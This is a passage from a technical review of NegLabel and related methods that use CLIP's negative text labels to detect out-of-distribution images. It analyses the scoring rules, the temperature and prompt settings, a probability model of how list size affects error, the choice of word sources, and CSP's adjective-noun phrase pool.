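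where $|g|$ is the number of negative labels in the group. The image that is equally similar to everything now scores 0.5, however many words or groups there are. This makes 0.5 easier to interpret, though it doesn't guarantee that 95% of ID images will pass.

The more reliable way to set a threshold is to collect some images known to be ID and use the 5th percentile of their scores. This is no longer strictly zero-shot, but it needs no training. With 20 images, the threshold would depend on the lowest one or two scores, so a few hundred would be much safer. The user would also have to recalculate the threshold after any change to the word list, prompt, temperature or number of groups.

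### Other ways to combine the two lists

Jiang and colleagues compared nine scores on ImageNet-1k without grouping. Some count matches, meaning similarities of at least 0.25. The scores that subtract include a factor of 0.1 to compensate for having ten times as many negative labels as ID labels.

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax share of all ID labels (NegLabel) | 93.76 | 28.19 |
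| Softmax share of the best ID label | 93.46 | 27.48 |
| Best ID similarity ÷ sum of all similarities | 92.98 | 30.87 |
| ID matches ÷ all matches | 90.07 | 40.53 |
| Best ID similarity, no negative labels | 86.87 | 61.25 |
| ID matches − 0.1 × negative matches | 85.33 | 41.43 |
| Sum of ID similarities − 0.1 × sum of negative similarities | 81.27 | 65.51 |
| Sum of ID similarities ÷ sum of all similarities | 80.21 | 68.26 |
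| Number of negative matches, sign reversed | 78.12 | 60.97 |

The scores that add up raw similarities do badly because most labels are unrelated to any given image. A daisy photograph has one very relevant ID label and 999 others, whose combined similarities far outweigh the relevant label's in a plain sum. The linear score, which subtracts one sum from the other, does worse on both measures than using the best ID similarity with no negative labels.

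Exponentiation solves this by giving nearly all the weight to the best matches. Jiang and colleagues point to the two proportional scores that sum over the ID labels, where exponentiation cuts FPR95 from 68.26% to 28.19%. But when the numerator contains only the best ID label, exponentiation cuts FPR95 only from 30.87% to 27.48%. So most of the gain seems to come from keeping irrelevant ID labels from outweighing the relevant one, which taking the maximum also does.

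The last score in the table uses the ID labels only to choose the negative labels. It then counts how many negative labels an image matches, as in the probability model that Jiang and colleagues use to explain why more words help. Its AUROC averages 78.12% but varies widely between collections. On iNaturalist's plants, it reaches an AUROC of 98.97% with an FPR95 of 3.47%, while on the scenes in Places it gets 62.04% and 89.44%. Negative labels alone can nearly solve an easy collection, but harder ones also require comparison with the ID labels.

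Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing cosine similarity with L1 distance and KL divergence. Both raised average FPR95 above 66%, which is not surprising because the model was trained with cosine similarity.

### Temperature

A temperature of 0.01 is a sensible default, though results are not very sensitive to its exact value. Average FPR95 stays between 25.24% and 27.59% for temperatures from 0.001 to about 0.016. It is lowest at 0.0063, while 0.01 gives 25.40% and ties for the highest AUROC in this range. At 0.01, the score is close to a yes-or-no test because only labels near the highest similarity have much weight.

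Jiang and colleagues' results for higher temperatures appear to contain an error. FPR95 climbs to 58.93% at a temperature of 0.0251, then drops to 27.05% at 0.0316. After that, the results seem to repeat those for lower temperatures. The row for 0.1585 matches the row for 0.0025 to within 0.1 points on every collection, and the row for 0.2512 nearly matches the row for 0.005. The score should not behave like this, because raising the temperature steadily reduces the advantage of the best matches.

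Mislabelled temperatures are the most likely explanation. The version published at the ICLR 2024 conference has the same rows, so it neither confirms this nor rules it out. The values above about 0.03 need to be checked by rerunning the experiment before anyone uses them, and the steep rise just before that point is also doubtful.

A separate experiment confirms that a temperature of 1 is far too high for this formula on ImageNet-1k. Jiang and colleagues reran Fort and colleagues' method with the names of the actual OOD classes as the extra labels, and FPR95 was 64.20% at a temperature of 1 and 14.69% at 0.01. The 14.69% is also a useful reference point for NegLabel, which has an FPR95 of 25.40% using words chosen without knowing what the OOD images show.

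### Prompt wording

The prompt matters more than the number of groups or small changes in temperature. Jiang and colleagues tested eight templates. These are the FPR95 values, in percent, for six of them:

| Prompt | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark photo of a daisy. | 14.16 | 50.16 | 64.75 | 86.91 | 54.00 |
| A blurry photo of a daisy. | 5.74 | 47.36 | 61.76 | 71.70 | 46.64 |
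| A photo of a daisy. | 1.74 | 26.35 | 46.92 | 72.11 | 36.78 |
| A good photo of a daisy. | 2.01 | 22.71 | 43.99 | 61.90 | 32.65 |
| daisy. | 1.91 | 19.32 | 32.79 | 59.34 | 28.34 |
| The nice daisy. | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |

They argue that an OOD photograph may well be dark or blurry, and would then resemble "a blurry photo of a daisy" whatever it shows. A positive word such as "good" makes this less likely. This can only be part of the explanation, because the negative labels use the same template, so a fitting adjective should raise the image's similarity to both lists.

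"The nice" does better overall than the bare class name only because of its results on Textures. The bare name does better on SUN and Places and equally well on iNaturalist, and without Textures it would have the lower average, at 18.0% against 19.3%. Jiang and colleagues compared the templates on the same four collections they used for their main result, so the average may be slightly higher than 25.40% on new data. For an application that resembles SUN or Places more than Textures, the bare name is worth trying first.

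Lee and colleagues also found that detectors of this kind were highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, though they coped well with common image noise. Using several phrases can reduce the dependence on any one of them. CSP, the extension of NegLabel introduced in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2024), uses prefixes that include "the good", "a photo of the nice" and "a close-up photo of the nice". The baselines in its ablation study use these prefixes too, so their results are not directly comparable with NegLabel's published 25.40%.

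### Cost per image

NegLabel adds little computation per image because the text vectors are computed in advance and the detector reuses the image vector that CLIP already produces for classification. The extra work is about $2MD$ arithmetic operations, where $D$ is the length of the vectors. With 10,000 negative labels and 512 dimensions, that is about 10 million operations per image. The text vectors take up about 20 megabytes at standard precision. Grouping adds almost no computation, since it only changes how the method adds up similarities it has already computed. It also doesn't change the classifier's choice among the ID labels.

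Jiang and colleagues report that detection takes about 1 millisecond per image and adds less than 1% to CLIP's running time. The 1 millisecond may include encoding the image, because if it covered only the extra work, CLIP itself would need more than 100 milliseconds per image. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a much faster speed, 408 images per second on an RTX 3090 graphics card (about 2.5 milliseconds each), for a method that does more work per image than NegLabel.

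Methods that keep updating their negative vectors during use are slower than NegLabel, though not prohibitively so. Xu and colleagues measured 6.7 milliseconds per image for their own method on an RTX 3090 and 5.8 milliseconds for AdaNeg, an earlier method of this type. Such timings vary with batch size and hardware, so they show only roughly how much slower these methods are.

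## How many words to use, and why they help

On ImageNet-1k, NegLabel's FPR95 falls from 36.14% with 1,000 mined words to 25.40% with 10,000, then rises to 31.67% with 50,000. Jiang and colleagues explain the fall with a probability model in which each negative label is a weak yes-or-no test, and many weak tests together can make a strong one. But the model predicts far fewer errors than occurred in the experiments, and in its original form it doesn't predict the rise.

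### A detector that counts matches

An image activates a negative label when its similarity to that label exceeds a threshold. Suppose that an ID image activates each negative label with probability $p_1$, that an OOD image does so with a higher probability $p_2$, and that the activations are independent. A toy detector ignores the ID labels, counts how many of the $M$ negative labels an image activates, and rejects the image if the count is too high.

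The count follows a binomial distribution with mean $Mp$ and variance $Mp(1-p)$. If $Mp$ and $M(1-p)$ are both at least 5, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance is a usable approximation. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must set its limit 1.645 standard deviations above the average ID count:

$$t=Mp_1+1.645\sqrt{Mp_1(1-p_1)}$$

FPR95 is the share of OOD images with a count below this limit. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, then

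$$\mathrm{FPR95}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-Mp_2}{\sqrt{Mp_2(1-p_2)}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{p_2(1-p_2)}}-\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

If $p_1=0.01$ and $p_2=0.02$, a single word gives almost no information about an image, and the formula becomes $\Phi(1.169-0.0714\sqrt{M})$. With 500 words, an ID image activates 5 on average and an OOD image 10, and FPR95 is about 33%. With 1,000 words, FPR95 falls to 14%. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 200, the limit is 116, and only about one OOD image in a billion is mistaken for ID.

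The figure for 500 words is rough because match counts are whole numbers. Calculated exactly, a limit of 8 matches accepts 93% of ID images and 33% of OOD images, while a limit of 9 accepts 97% and 46%.

More words help because the distance between the two averages grows in proportion to $M$, while the random spread around each average grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. But the quality of the words matters more than their number, because if the gap $p_2-p_1$ is half as large, the detector needs roughly four times as many words to get the same error. The model therefore supports using NegMining, which tries to widen the gap by choosing words that ID images rarely activate.

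### Why the real error is so much higher

The measured FPR95 with 10,000 words is 25.40%, while the toy model predicts one in a billion. The 25.40% comes from the full NegLabel score, which also uses the ID labels. The score that only counts matches, as the toy detector does, is even further from the prediction, with an FPR95 of 60.97%.

One weak point is the assumption that $p_1$ is below $p_2$. Jiang and colleagues take it from their definition of a negative label as a word that matches ID images less well than OOD images. But NegMining selects words without comparing them with any images. Xu and colleagues describe the selected words as an approximation of the true OOD labels, and *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that cosine similarity is not guaranteed to capture whether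 two words are related in meaning. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, using 1,000 words would make the detector accept practically every OOD image. The counting score's AUROC of 62.04% on Places suggests that $p_2$ is only slightly above $p_1$ for that collection.

In the model, every word also has the same probability. Jiang and colleagues relax this in an appendix by giving each word its own probability, and the count is still approximately normal. But this cannot explain the missing errors. If the probabilities have average $q$ and variance $v$ across the words, the variance of the count falls from $Mq(1-q)$ to $M(q(1-q)-v)$. With the same averages, this makes the predicted error even lower whenever the average OOD count is above the limit.

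The assumption that words activate independently is harder to defend. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, by Chen, Gao and Xu, gives the example of "smartphone", "mobile phone" and "cellphone", whose activations all depend on whether the picture shows a phone. Three such words provide little more evidence than one. If 10,000 words came in sets of ten that always activated together, they would provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent words, and the predicted FPR95 would be 14% again. In sets of twenty, it would be 33%.

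A further problem is that images differ from one another. A cluttered street scene may activate many more words than a plain photograph of a cup, even if both are ID. Suppose that the activation probability varies between ID images with a standard deviation of 0.004 around the average of 0.01, and between OOD images with a standard deviation of 0.008 around 0.02. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$, this adds $M(M-1)\sigma^2$ to the variance of the count, so the spread now grows almost as fast as the distance between the averages. Assuming normal distributions throughout, the predicted FPR95 changes as follows:

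| Number of words | Same probability for all images of a kind | Probability varies between images |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 43% |
| 10,000 | One in a billion | 35% |
| No limit | 0% | 33% |

These standard deviations are invented, but the plateau does not depend on their exact values. Once there are enough words to estimate how readily each image activates them, adding more only makes that estimate more precise. An ID image that activates an unusually large number of words will still look like an OOD image.

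Random words are a good test of this explanation. A larger random sample is no closer to the ID labels than a smaller one, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ stay the same as the list grows, and the original model predicts that the error will fall towards zero. However, Jiang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first thousand words. Over ten runs at each size, the average FPR95 was 45.00% with 100 random words, 35.69% with 1,000, 34.69% with 10,000 and 34.03% with 50,000.

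Synonyms are unlikely to be the main cause of this plateau. A random sample of 1,000 words contains less than 2% of the dictionary, so it will rarely include both "smartphone" and "cellphone". Looser relationships between words may matter more. For example, a photograph of a fern may be moderately similar to hundreds of plant names, which gives it an unusually high activation probability.

Peng and colleagues reach a related conclusion by treating the NegLabel score as a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an average by sampling. The ideal score would average over sets of words drawn from the true distribution of negative labels. NegLabel draws its words from a substitute distribution, so more words reduce the random error of the estimate but leave its bias. The random-word experiment has the same pattern. Between 100 and 50,000 words, the standard deviation of FPR95 across runs fell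 from 2.08 points to 0.05, while the average levelled off at around 34%. (Part of the fall in the standard deviation has a simpler cause, since two samples of 50,000 words from a dictionary of about 70,000 must overlap heavily.)

Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected error of the logarithm of their own corrected score. The bound is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of dictionary words, and the other as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sampled labels that are similar in meaning to an ID label. Adding dictionary words therefore reduces only the first term. Both terms also contain the factor $e^{3\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ is one divided by the temperature. At NegLabel's temperature of 0.01, that factor is about $10^{65}$, so no dictionary is large enough to make the bound useful for choosing a list size.

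### Why the error rises again

Longer mined lists include words closer to the ID labels, and Chen and colleagues build this into the model. They let $r$ be the share of the candidate pool in use, so a pool of $C$ words supplies $M=rC$ negative labels. The average probability that an ID image activates a negative label, $q_1(r)$, starts at a low value $q_0$ and rises as $r$ grows. The corresponding probability for OOD images, $q_2$, stays constant. They assume the two probabilities are equal when the list includes the whole pool.

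To simplify the algebra, they set the limit so that the detector accepts 50% of ID images instead of 95%:

$$\mathrm{FPR50}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{rC}\,\big(q_2-q_1(r)\big)}{\sqrt{q_2(1-q_2)-v_2}}\right)$$

Here $v_2$ is the variance of the OOD activation probabilities across words. As $r$ grows, $\sqrt{rC}$ rises because there are more tests, but the gap $q_2-q_1(r)$ falls because the tests get worse. If $q_1$ rises linearly with $r$, the gap is $(q_2-q_0)(1-r)$ and the error is lowest where $\sqrt{r}\,(1-r)$ is highest, at $r=1/3$.

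Chen and colleagues found both effects in the photographs they examined. Their list lacked the word "waffle", and the detector accepted a picture of a waffle as the ID class "waffle iron". They explain that the selection discards candidates similar to the ID labels, which can remove the correct name for an OOD image. In the opposite case, CLIP matched an ImageNet photograph of a coho salmon to the negative label "chum salmon", and the detector rejected it.

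We can return to the earlier example and let $p_1$ rise in a straight line from 0.01 to 0.02 over a pool of 70,000 words. These are the predicted and measured values of FPR95:

| Number of words | Predicted, $p_1$ constant | Predicted, $p_1$ rising | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 15% | 36.14% |
| 10,000 | One in a billion | Less than 0.0001% | 25.40% |
| 50,000 | Practically 0% | 0.12% | 31.67% |

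The refined model correctly predicts that the error falls and then rises. But its predictions are still far too low because it still assumes independence and ignores differences between images.

It also puts the best list size in the wrong place if $q_1$ rises in a straight line. Chen and colleagues reran NegLabel with different shares of the pool:

| Share of the pool used | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
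| 2% | 32.89% |
| 5% | 27.98% |
| 10% | 25.99% |
| 15% | 25.55% |
| 20% | 25.74% |
| 30% | 27.01% |
| 50% | 29.09% |
| 100% | 33.91% |

The minimum is at 15%, less than half the predicted share, possibly because ID images start activating the added words sooner than a straight line would suggest. The straight line was only a simplification, so this difference does not seriously weaken the general argument.

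The endpoint, where the full pool is used, is a bigger problem. If ID and OOD images were equally likely to activate the words in that pool, counting activations would be no better than guessing and FPR95 would be 95%, but the measured value is 33.91%. Much of the difference must come from the ID labels, which the real score uses and the counting model leaves out. The refinement therefore describes how the usefulness of the negative labels changes, but it can't predict the whole detector's performance.

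Chen and colleagues criticise the original model for assuming a constant gap and concluding that more words are always better. This describes the formula accurately, but Jiang and colleagues had already warned against taking it literally. They wrote that additional words would eventually distinguish ID from OOD images less well or overlap in meaning with words already on the list, and that $p_1$ could even exceed $p_2$. The refinement expresses mathematically how additional words become less able to distinguish the two kinds of image.

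Using anything from 10% to 20% of WordNet works about equally well on average, but the best number depends on the OOD images. On iNaturalist's plants, FPR95 is 2.59% with 200 mined words, falls to its lowest value of 1.17% with 2,000, and rises to 6.89% with 50,000. On SUN, Places and Textures, 10,000 words give the lowest FPR95 of the sizes tested. Compared with 2,000 words, 10,000 words raise FPR95 by less than a percentage point on the plants and lower it by between 4 and 9 points on the other collections, so a user who doesn't know what the unfamiliar images will show has good reason to choose the longer list.

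### Why the first 100 mined words fail

With only 100 words, random selection beats NegMining by a wide margin, with an AUROC of 90.27% against 53.16%. That seems to contradict the whole case for choosing distant words. But another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that the problem is confined to the top of the ranking. They split the usual 10,000 mined words into 100 groups and tested the detector with only some of those groups, picked at random. Peng and colleagues describe the groups themselves as random, so this amounts to sampling from the mined list. The table compares FPR95 for the three ways of getting a list of a given length:

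| Number of words | Highest-ranked words | Sample of the 10,000 mined words | Random words from WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 36.58% | 45.00% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 27.48% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 30.42% | 26.30% | 34.99% |
| 5,000 | 26.63% | 25.67% | 34.67% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 25.40% | 34.69% |

A sample of 100 mined words is better than 100 random words and nearly as good as the 1,000 highest-ranked ones. Mining 10,000 words and sampling from them is therefore a better way to get a short list than keeping only the most distant words. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the sampled lists keep groups of 100 words while the other lists presumably use NegLabel's default of 100 groups, which puts only one word in each group when the list has 100 words. But random words work reasonably well with the same grouping, so grouping alone can't explain why the top 100 fail.

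Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that the highest-ranked words are far from OOD images too. In the model, this means that $p_1$ and $p_2$ are almost equal, which is plausible for words at the extreme edge of the dictionary. However, the explanation conflicts with Chen and colleagues' later assumption that $q_2$ is constant, because it implies that OOD images activate the first words less often than later ones.

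The explanation works for a detector that only counts matches, but not for the NegLabel score. If the negative labels were useless, with the same small weight for every image, the score would rank images by the total weight of their ID labels. Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 86.87% for the best ID similarity alone and 79.57% for the energy score, an older method that also adds up exponentials over the known classes. With useless words, the AUROC should therefore be around 80%, not 53%.

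Rounding might account for the rest. At a temperature of 0.01, an ID label with a similarity of 0.28 has about 66 million times the weight of a negative label at 0.10. The score for a group with only that negative label is about 0.000000015 below 1, a difference too small for single precision, so the score rounds to exactly 1. In half precision, this happens once the ID label's similarity is about 0.083 higher than the negative label's. If most images received the same score, AUROC would move towards 50% and FPR95 towards 100%, and the results are close to that on all four collections. Rounding would also make it less surprising that AUROC on iNaturalist jumps from 53.18% with 100 mined words to 99.23% with 200.

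Computing the logarithm of the ratio between negative and ID weights would test this conjecture, because the logarithm preserves such small differences. If the top 100 words still failed, there would have to be another cause.

### How much of the gain comes from the words

On the same benchmark, Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 43.93% for MCM, 34.69% for NegLabel with 10,000 random words and 25.40% with 10,000 mined words. Adding words and choosing them well may each lower FPR95 by about nine points.

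Only the second half of that conclusion is secure. The two versions of NegLabel use the same prompt, temperature, number of words and grouping, so the fall from 34.69% to 25.40% comes from the choice of words. MCM differs from both in several other ways. It uses the score of the best-matching ID label instead of the sum over all ID labels. The version by Ming and colleagues also uses a temperature of 1 and the prompt "this is a photo of a daisy", while NegLabel's best results use "The nice daisy."

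The prompt could account for much of the difference. With "A photo of a daisy.", which is close to MCM's wording, NegLabel's FPR95 with 10,000 mined words is 36.78%, and its lead over MCM shrinks from 18.5 points to about 7. Both leads use the MCM figure from Jiang and colleagues, who don't give MCM's prompt when they describe their settings. With the slightly lower figure that Ming and colleagues published for MCM, 42.74%, the lead shrinks to 6 points.

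The new wording may also help a detector without negative labels. Both groups tested a detector that scores each image by its largest raw similarity to any ID label, using ImageNet-1k and CLIP-B/16. Ming and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 69.08%, while Jiang and colleagues got 61.25% in a table whose other results match the "nice" prompt. The prompt is the most obvious difference between the two tests, but the software or image samples may also have differed. If MCM gained as much from the wording, its FPR95 would be about 35%, roughly the same as NegLabel with random words.

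Random words could still be useful in that case, because their effect varies greatly between collections, but the size of their average contribution remains unknown. A fair test would run MCM with the prompt "The nice daisy." at both temperatures on the same images. Running the sum over ID labels with the same prompt and no negative labels would also help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the score's form.

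### Where the gain appears

The average hides large differences between the four OOD collections. These are the values of FPR95, with the last column showing mined words under a prompt close to MCM's:

| Collection | MCM | Random words | Mined words | Mined words, "A photo of a daisy." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 9.11% | 1.91% | 1.74% |
| SUN | 38.80% | 28.67% | 20.53% | 26.35% |
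| Places | 46.20% | 45.10% | 35.59% | 46.92% |
| Textures | 58.50% | 55.87% | 43.56% | 72.11% |

Random words do much better than MCM on iNaturalist and SUN but about the same on Places and Textures. More than 60% of their average advantage comes from iNaturalist. On Places, their AUROC is slightly lower than MCM's (89.54% against 90.31%).

Mining lowers the error on every collection by 7 to 12 points. The improvement is largest on Textures and smallest on iNaturalist, where random words had already removed most of the errors. With the prompt closer to MCM's, however, NegLabel is no better than MCM on Places and much worse on Textures. Its advantage is therefore well established on iNaturalist and, to a lesser degree, on SUN, but on Places and Textures it depends on the wording of the prompt.

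Jiang and colleagues attribute the near-perfect result on iNaturalist to how much its categories differ from those of ImageNet-1k, a difference they consider the largest among the four pairings. They argue that negative labels are especially useful for this pairing. ImageNet-1k has many classes of animals and food, while the iNaturalist test images show plants. Chen and colleagues add that the 10,000 test images come from 110 plant classes, selected by hand because they do not appear in ImageNet-1k.

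The difference between plants and animals can't be the full explanation, because it should also help MCM, which still accepts almost a third of the plant photographs. NegLabel adds a dictionary with many plant names, including the obscure Latin ones that NegMining tends to favour. The name of any similar plant may fit a plant photograph better than the ID labels do, even if it names a different species.

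An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this account. When they replaced WordNet with a list of the 20,000 most common English words, NegLabel's FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 1.91% to 65.43%. The ID classes and the plant photographs were the same, so the difference between animals and plants had not changed. FPR95 rose by less than 4 points on SUN and fell slightly on Places. The result on iNaturalist therefore depends on how well the dictionary covers the unfamiliar images, and a user can't assume the same performance for other kinds of objects.

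Jiang and colleagues point out that landscapes in SUN and Places often contain several things besides the one named in the label, which makes them easier to confuse with ID images. Some of these pictures show an ImageNet class. Chen and colleagues found a Places photograph of a man skiing that is labelled "ski slope", and "ski" is an ID label. More negative labels might lead the detector to reject such a picture, which would improve its measured FPR95 without making its answer more accurate.

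## Choosing and extending the source of words

All the ImageNet results so far used words mined from WordNet. Other word lists do worse under the same selection rule, and with some of them the detector does no better than MCM, which uses no negative labels.

### Comparing word lists

Jiang and colleagues ran NegMining on two other sources. One was a list of about 370,000 English words tagged by part of speech, from which they took the nouns and adjectives. The other was the titles of Wikipedia articles, in English and in French. To match the size of WordNet, they drew 70,000 candidates at random from each source and let NegMining choose 10,000 of them. The table also includes the nouns and adjectives from the list of common English words that Chen and colleagues tested. These are the values of FPR95, in percent:

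| Source | Candidates | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 70,000 | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| Part-of-speech list | 70,000 | 3.25 | 25.93 | 43.09 | 50.11 | 30.59 |
| English Wikipedia titles | 70,000 | 20.89 | 36.05 | 47.48 | 86.68 | 47.78 |
| Common English words | 17,000 | 65.43 | 24.22 | 34.83 | 67.75 | 48.06 |
| French Wikipedia titles | 70,000 | 47.18 | 48.79 | 46.30 | 76.33 | 54.65 |

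The paper gives the average for common English words as 43.02%, but the four results beside it average 48.06%, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The detector does about as well as MCM (43.93%) if the average is 43.02%, and somewhat worse if it is 48.06%.

The common words fail on iNaturalist's plants, as the previous section described, and also do badly on Textures, where some categories have unusual names, such as "crosshatched". Words for landscapes, like "valley" and "beach", are common, which fits the much better results on SUN and Places. The shorter list can't be the main reason for the failure, because 2,000 words mined from WordNet give an average of 30.42%.

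Jiang and colleagues don't explain why Wikipedia does so badly, but there are three likely reasons. Many titles name people, towns, films or sports seasons, which CLIP may not recognise and few test images show. Titles also contain few plain adjectives, which matter for Textures, where the English titles do worst. Finally, the comparison uses all of WordNet but only a sample of 70,000 titles from English Wikipedia, which has more than six million articles. The sample leaves out about 99% of them, including most of those about plants.

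Jiang and colleagues conclude from these results that negative labels work reasonably well with several sources and even across languages. That claim is too strong for the Wikipedia titles, since MCM has a lower average FPR95 and a higher AUROC than either set of them. The part-of-speech list supports the claim better.

### Why larger dictionaries disappoint

Chen and colleagues found that NegLabel's error rose when NegMining chose words from a larger dictionary. The error was 25.40% with the 70,000 words from WordNet 2.0, 29.19% with 121,000 words from WordNet 3.0, and 32.12% with all 319,000 nouns and adjectives from the part-of-speech list. Both larger dictionaries did worse than WordNet 2.0 on every OOD collection.

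Their first explanation is that large dictionaries add mostly rare words, which OOD images seldom activate. CLIP may not have learned to link a word to images, as with "metaphysics", "Lyapunov condition" or the name of someone who isn't famous. Or it may have learned the link, but the test set has no matching images, as with astronomical terms when the test photographs show everyday objects. Their second explanation is that large dictionaries add many synonyms of words already in the pool, which provide little new evidence.

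Both points explain why extra words fail to help, but not why they do harm. In the counting model from the previous section, a word that no image activates leaves every count unchanged, so it can raise the error only by taking the place of a better word. NegMining probably causes this, because it keeps the words farthest from the ID labels, and obscure words tend to be far from them. As a dictionary gains obscure words, the cut-off moves farther out and useful words at moderate distances drop off the list. Nobody has tested this directly, but comparing the lists mined from the two versions of WordNet would be a good start.

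Most of the difference between WordNet and the part-of-speech list comes from which words they contain rather than how many. When Jiang and colleagues sampled as many candidates from the part-of-speech list as WordNet has, FPR95 was already 5.2 points higher than with WordNet. Using the full list added only another 1.5 points.

### A pool of made-up phrases

A negative label doesn't have to be a real name for anything, because the detector only has to decide whether an image is ID. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to extend WordNet with phrases of their own. Their method, CSP, works in five steps:

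1. It keeps WordNet's nouns as ordinary candidates.
2. It attaches each WordNet adjective to a broad noun picked at random from a set of 14: area, creature, environment, item, landscape, object, pattern, place, scene, space, structure, thing, view and vista. This gives phrases such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place", which replace the bare adjectives in NegLabel's pool.
3. It encodes every candidate with several prompt templates and combines the resulting text vectors into one, so the extra prompts add no work per image.
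4. It applies NegMining to the nouns and phrases together and keeps the 15% farthest from the ID labels.
5. It scores images exactly as NegLabel does, with the same formula and grouping.

Chen and colleagues call these phrases the conjugated semantic pool because they reverse the role of ordinary names. The name "cat" specifies a category but not an appearance, so its text vector should lie near the centre of the images of white, grey and yawning cats. The phrase "white creature" instead describes a property that different categories share, so its vector should lie near images of white cats, white butterflies and polar bears.

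Broad phrases such as "white creature" help with OOD images that have no suitable name on the list. Suppose an image shows a white peacock and "peacock" is missing, either because the dictionary lacks it or NegMining discarded it for being too close to a known bird. "White creature" may still match the image better than any ID label does. The phrase can also help detect a polar bear that CLIP places closer to the wrong animal's name than to its own. If the known classes include many white animals, NegMining may drop the phrase, and if it doesn't, the phrase may match ID images too.

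To check that OOD images activate the phrases more often than ordinary words, Chen and colleagues measured the average share of the softmax that a single label receives. They multiplied the shares by 1,000:

| OOD collection | One ordinary label | One made-up phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.1356 | 0.0308 |
| SUN | 0.0923 | 0.2176 |
| Places | 0.0864 | 0.2213 |
| Textures | 0.0404 | 0.4435 |
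| Average | 0.0887 | 0.2283 |

A phrase gets 11 times the share of an ordinary label on Textures, but less than a quarter of an ordinary label's share on iNaturalist. Chen and colleagues explain that the plant photographs in iNaturalist look much alike, so most of the properties in the phrases never appear in them. These figures cover only OOD images, so they don't show whether ID images activate the phrases less.

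They also checked whether the phrases merely repeat the dictionary. Only 3.94% of the original labels had a closer neighbour among the phrases than among the other original labels, so the two pools overlap little. The check doesn't measure overlap within the phrases, where "white creature" and "pale creature", for example, would probably match the same pictures.

### Results by collection

With CLIP-B/16 and ImageNet-1k as the known classes, CSP's average FPR95 is 17.51%, which is 7.89 points lower than NegLabel's, and its AUROC is 95.76% instead of 94.21%. The last column below gives Jiang and colleagues' results with the names of the actual OOD classes as the extra labels:

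| OOD collection | NegLabel | CSP | True OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.54% | 1.47% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 13.66% | 7.11% |
| Places | 35.59% | 29.32% | 25.32% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 25.52% | 24.88% |
| Average | 25.40% | 17.51% | 14.69% |

On Textures and iNaturalist, CSP comes within a point of a detector that is given the true names. That detector does not set a strict upper limit, because it uses only those names and might improve with a different prompt. But the comparison suggests that better words would help mainly on SUN and Places.

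CSP changes both the words and the prompts, so the 7.89 points don't all come from the phrases. Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one at a time, with the new prompts in every row. These are the FPR95 values, in percent:

| Candidate pool | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1.40 | 16.63 | 33.90 | 57.62 | 27.39 |
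| Bare adjectives | 14.00 | 31.82 | 40.23 | 40.89 | 31.74 |
| Phrases | 13.94 | 17.58 | 32.43 | 18.74 | 20.67 |
| Nouns and bare adjectives | 1.51 | 16.52 | 32.00 | 47.39 | 24.36 |
| Nouns and phrases (CSP) | 1.54 | 13.82 | 29.69 | 25.78 | 17.71 |

The row for nouns and bare adjectives is in effect NegLabel with the new prompts. Its average is 24.36%, so the prompts account for about one point of the improvement. Replacing the bare adjectives with phrases accounts for the other 6.65 points. (The last row comes from a single run, which is why it differs slightly from 17.51%.)

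The effects of the new prompts and the phrases differ sharply across datasets. The prompts lower FPR95 by about 4 points on both SUN and Places, more than the phrases do. On Textures, the prompts raise it by almost 4 points, and the phrases then lower it by 21.6. Textures therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the phrases' average gain.

The nouns are still necessary. Without them, FPR95 on iNaturalist is 13.94%, because a phrase like "green thing" can't replace the name of a similar plant. On Textures, however, the phrases do better without the nouns.

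### How much depends on the 14 nouns

Most of the gain on Textures seems to come from one of the 14 nouns, "pattern". Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 15 random selections of 4, 7 or 10 nouns. In the six runs that included "pattern", FPR95 on Textures was between 20.6% and 24.1%. In the nine runs without it, FPR95 was between 40.7% and 45.7%.

A phrase like "striped pattern" comes close to naming what the pictures in Textures show. The average over all four collections was about 17.7% with "pattern" and 21.6% without it. The 21.6% figure better indicates how the phrases would do on unfamiliar images that none of the nouns describes so well. It is still almost 3 points lower than the result with adjectives alone.

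Chen and colleagues say that their nouns cover nearly all real-world objects, and that users can usually predict roughly what kinds of unfamiliar images will turn up. The second point is more useful in practice. More than half of the 14 nouns describe places or views, which suits SUN and Places, but none refers specifically to plants, food or vehicles. Someone sorting photographs from a kitchen could add "food" and "utensil" and leave out "vista". This requires no images but assumes some knowledge of the application.

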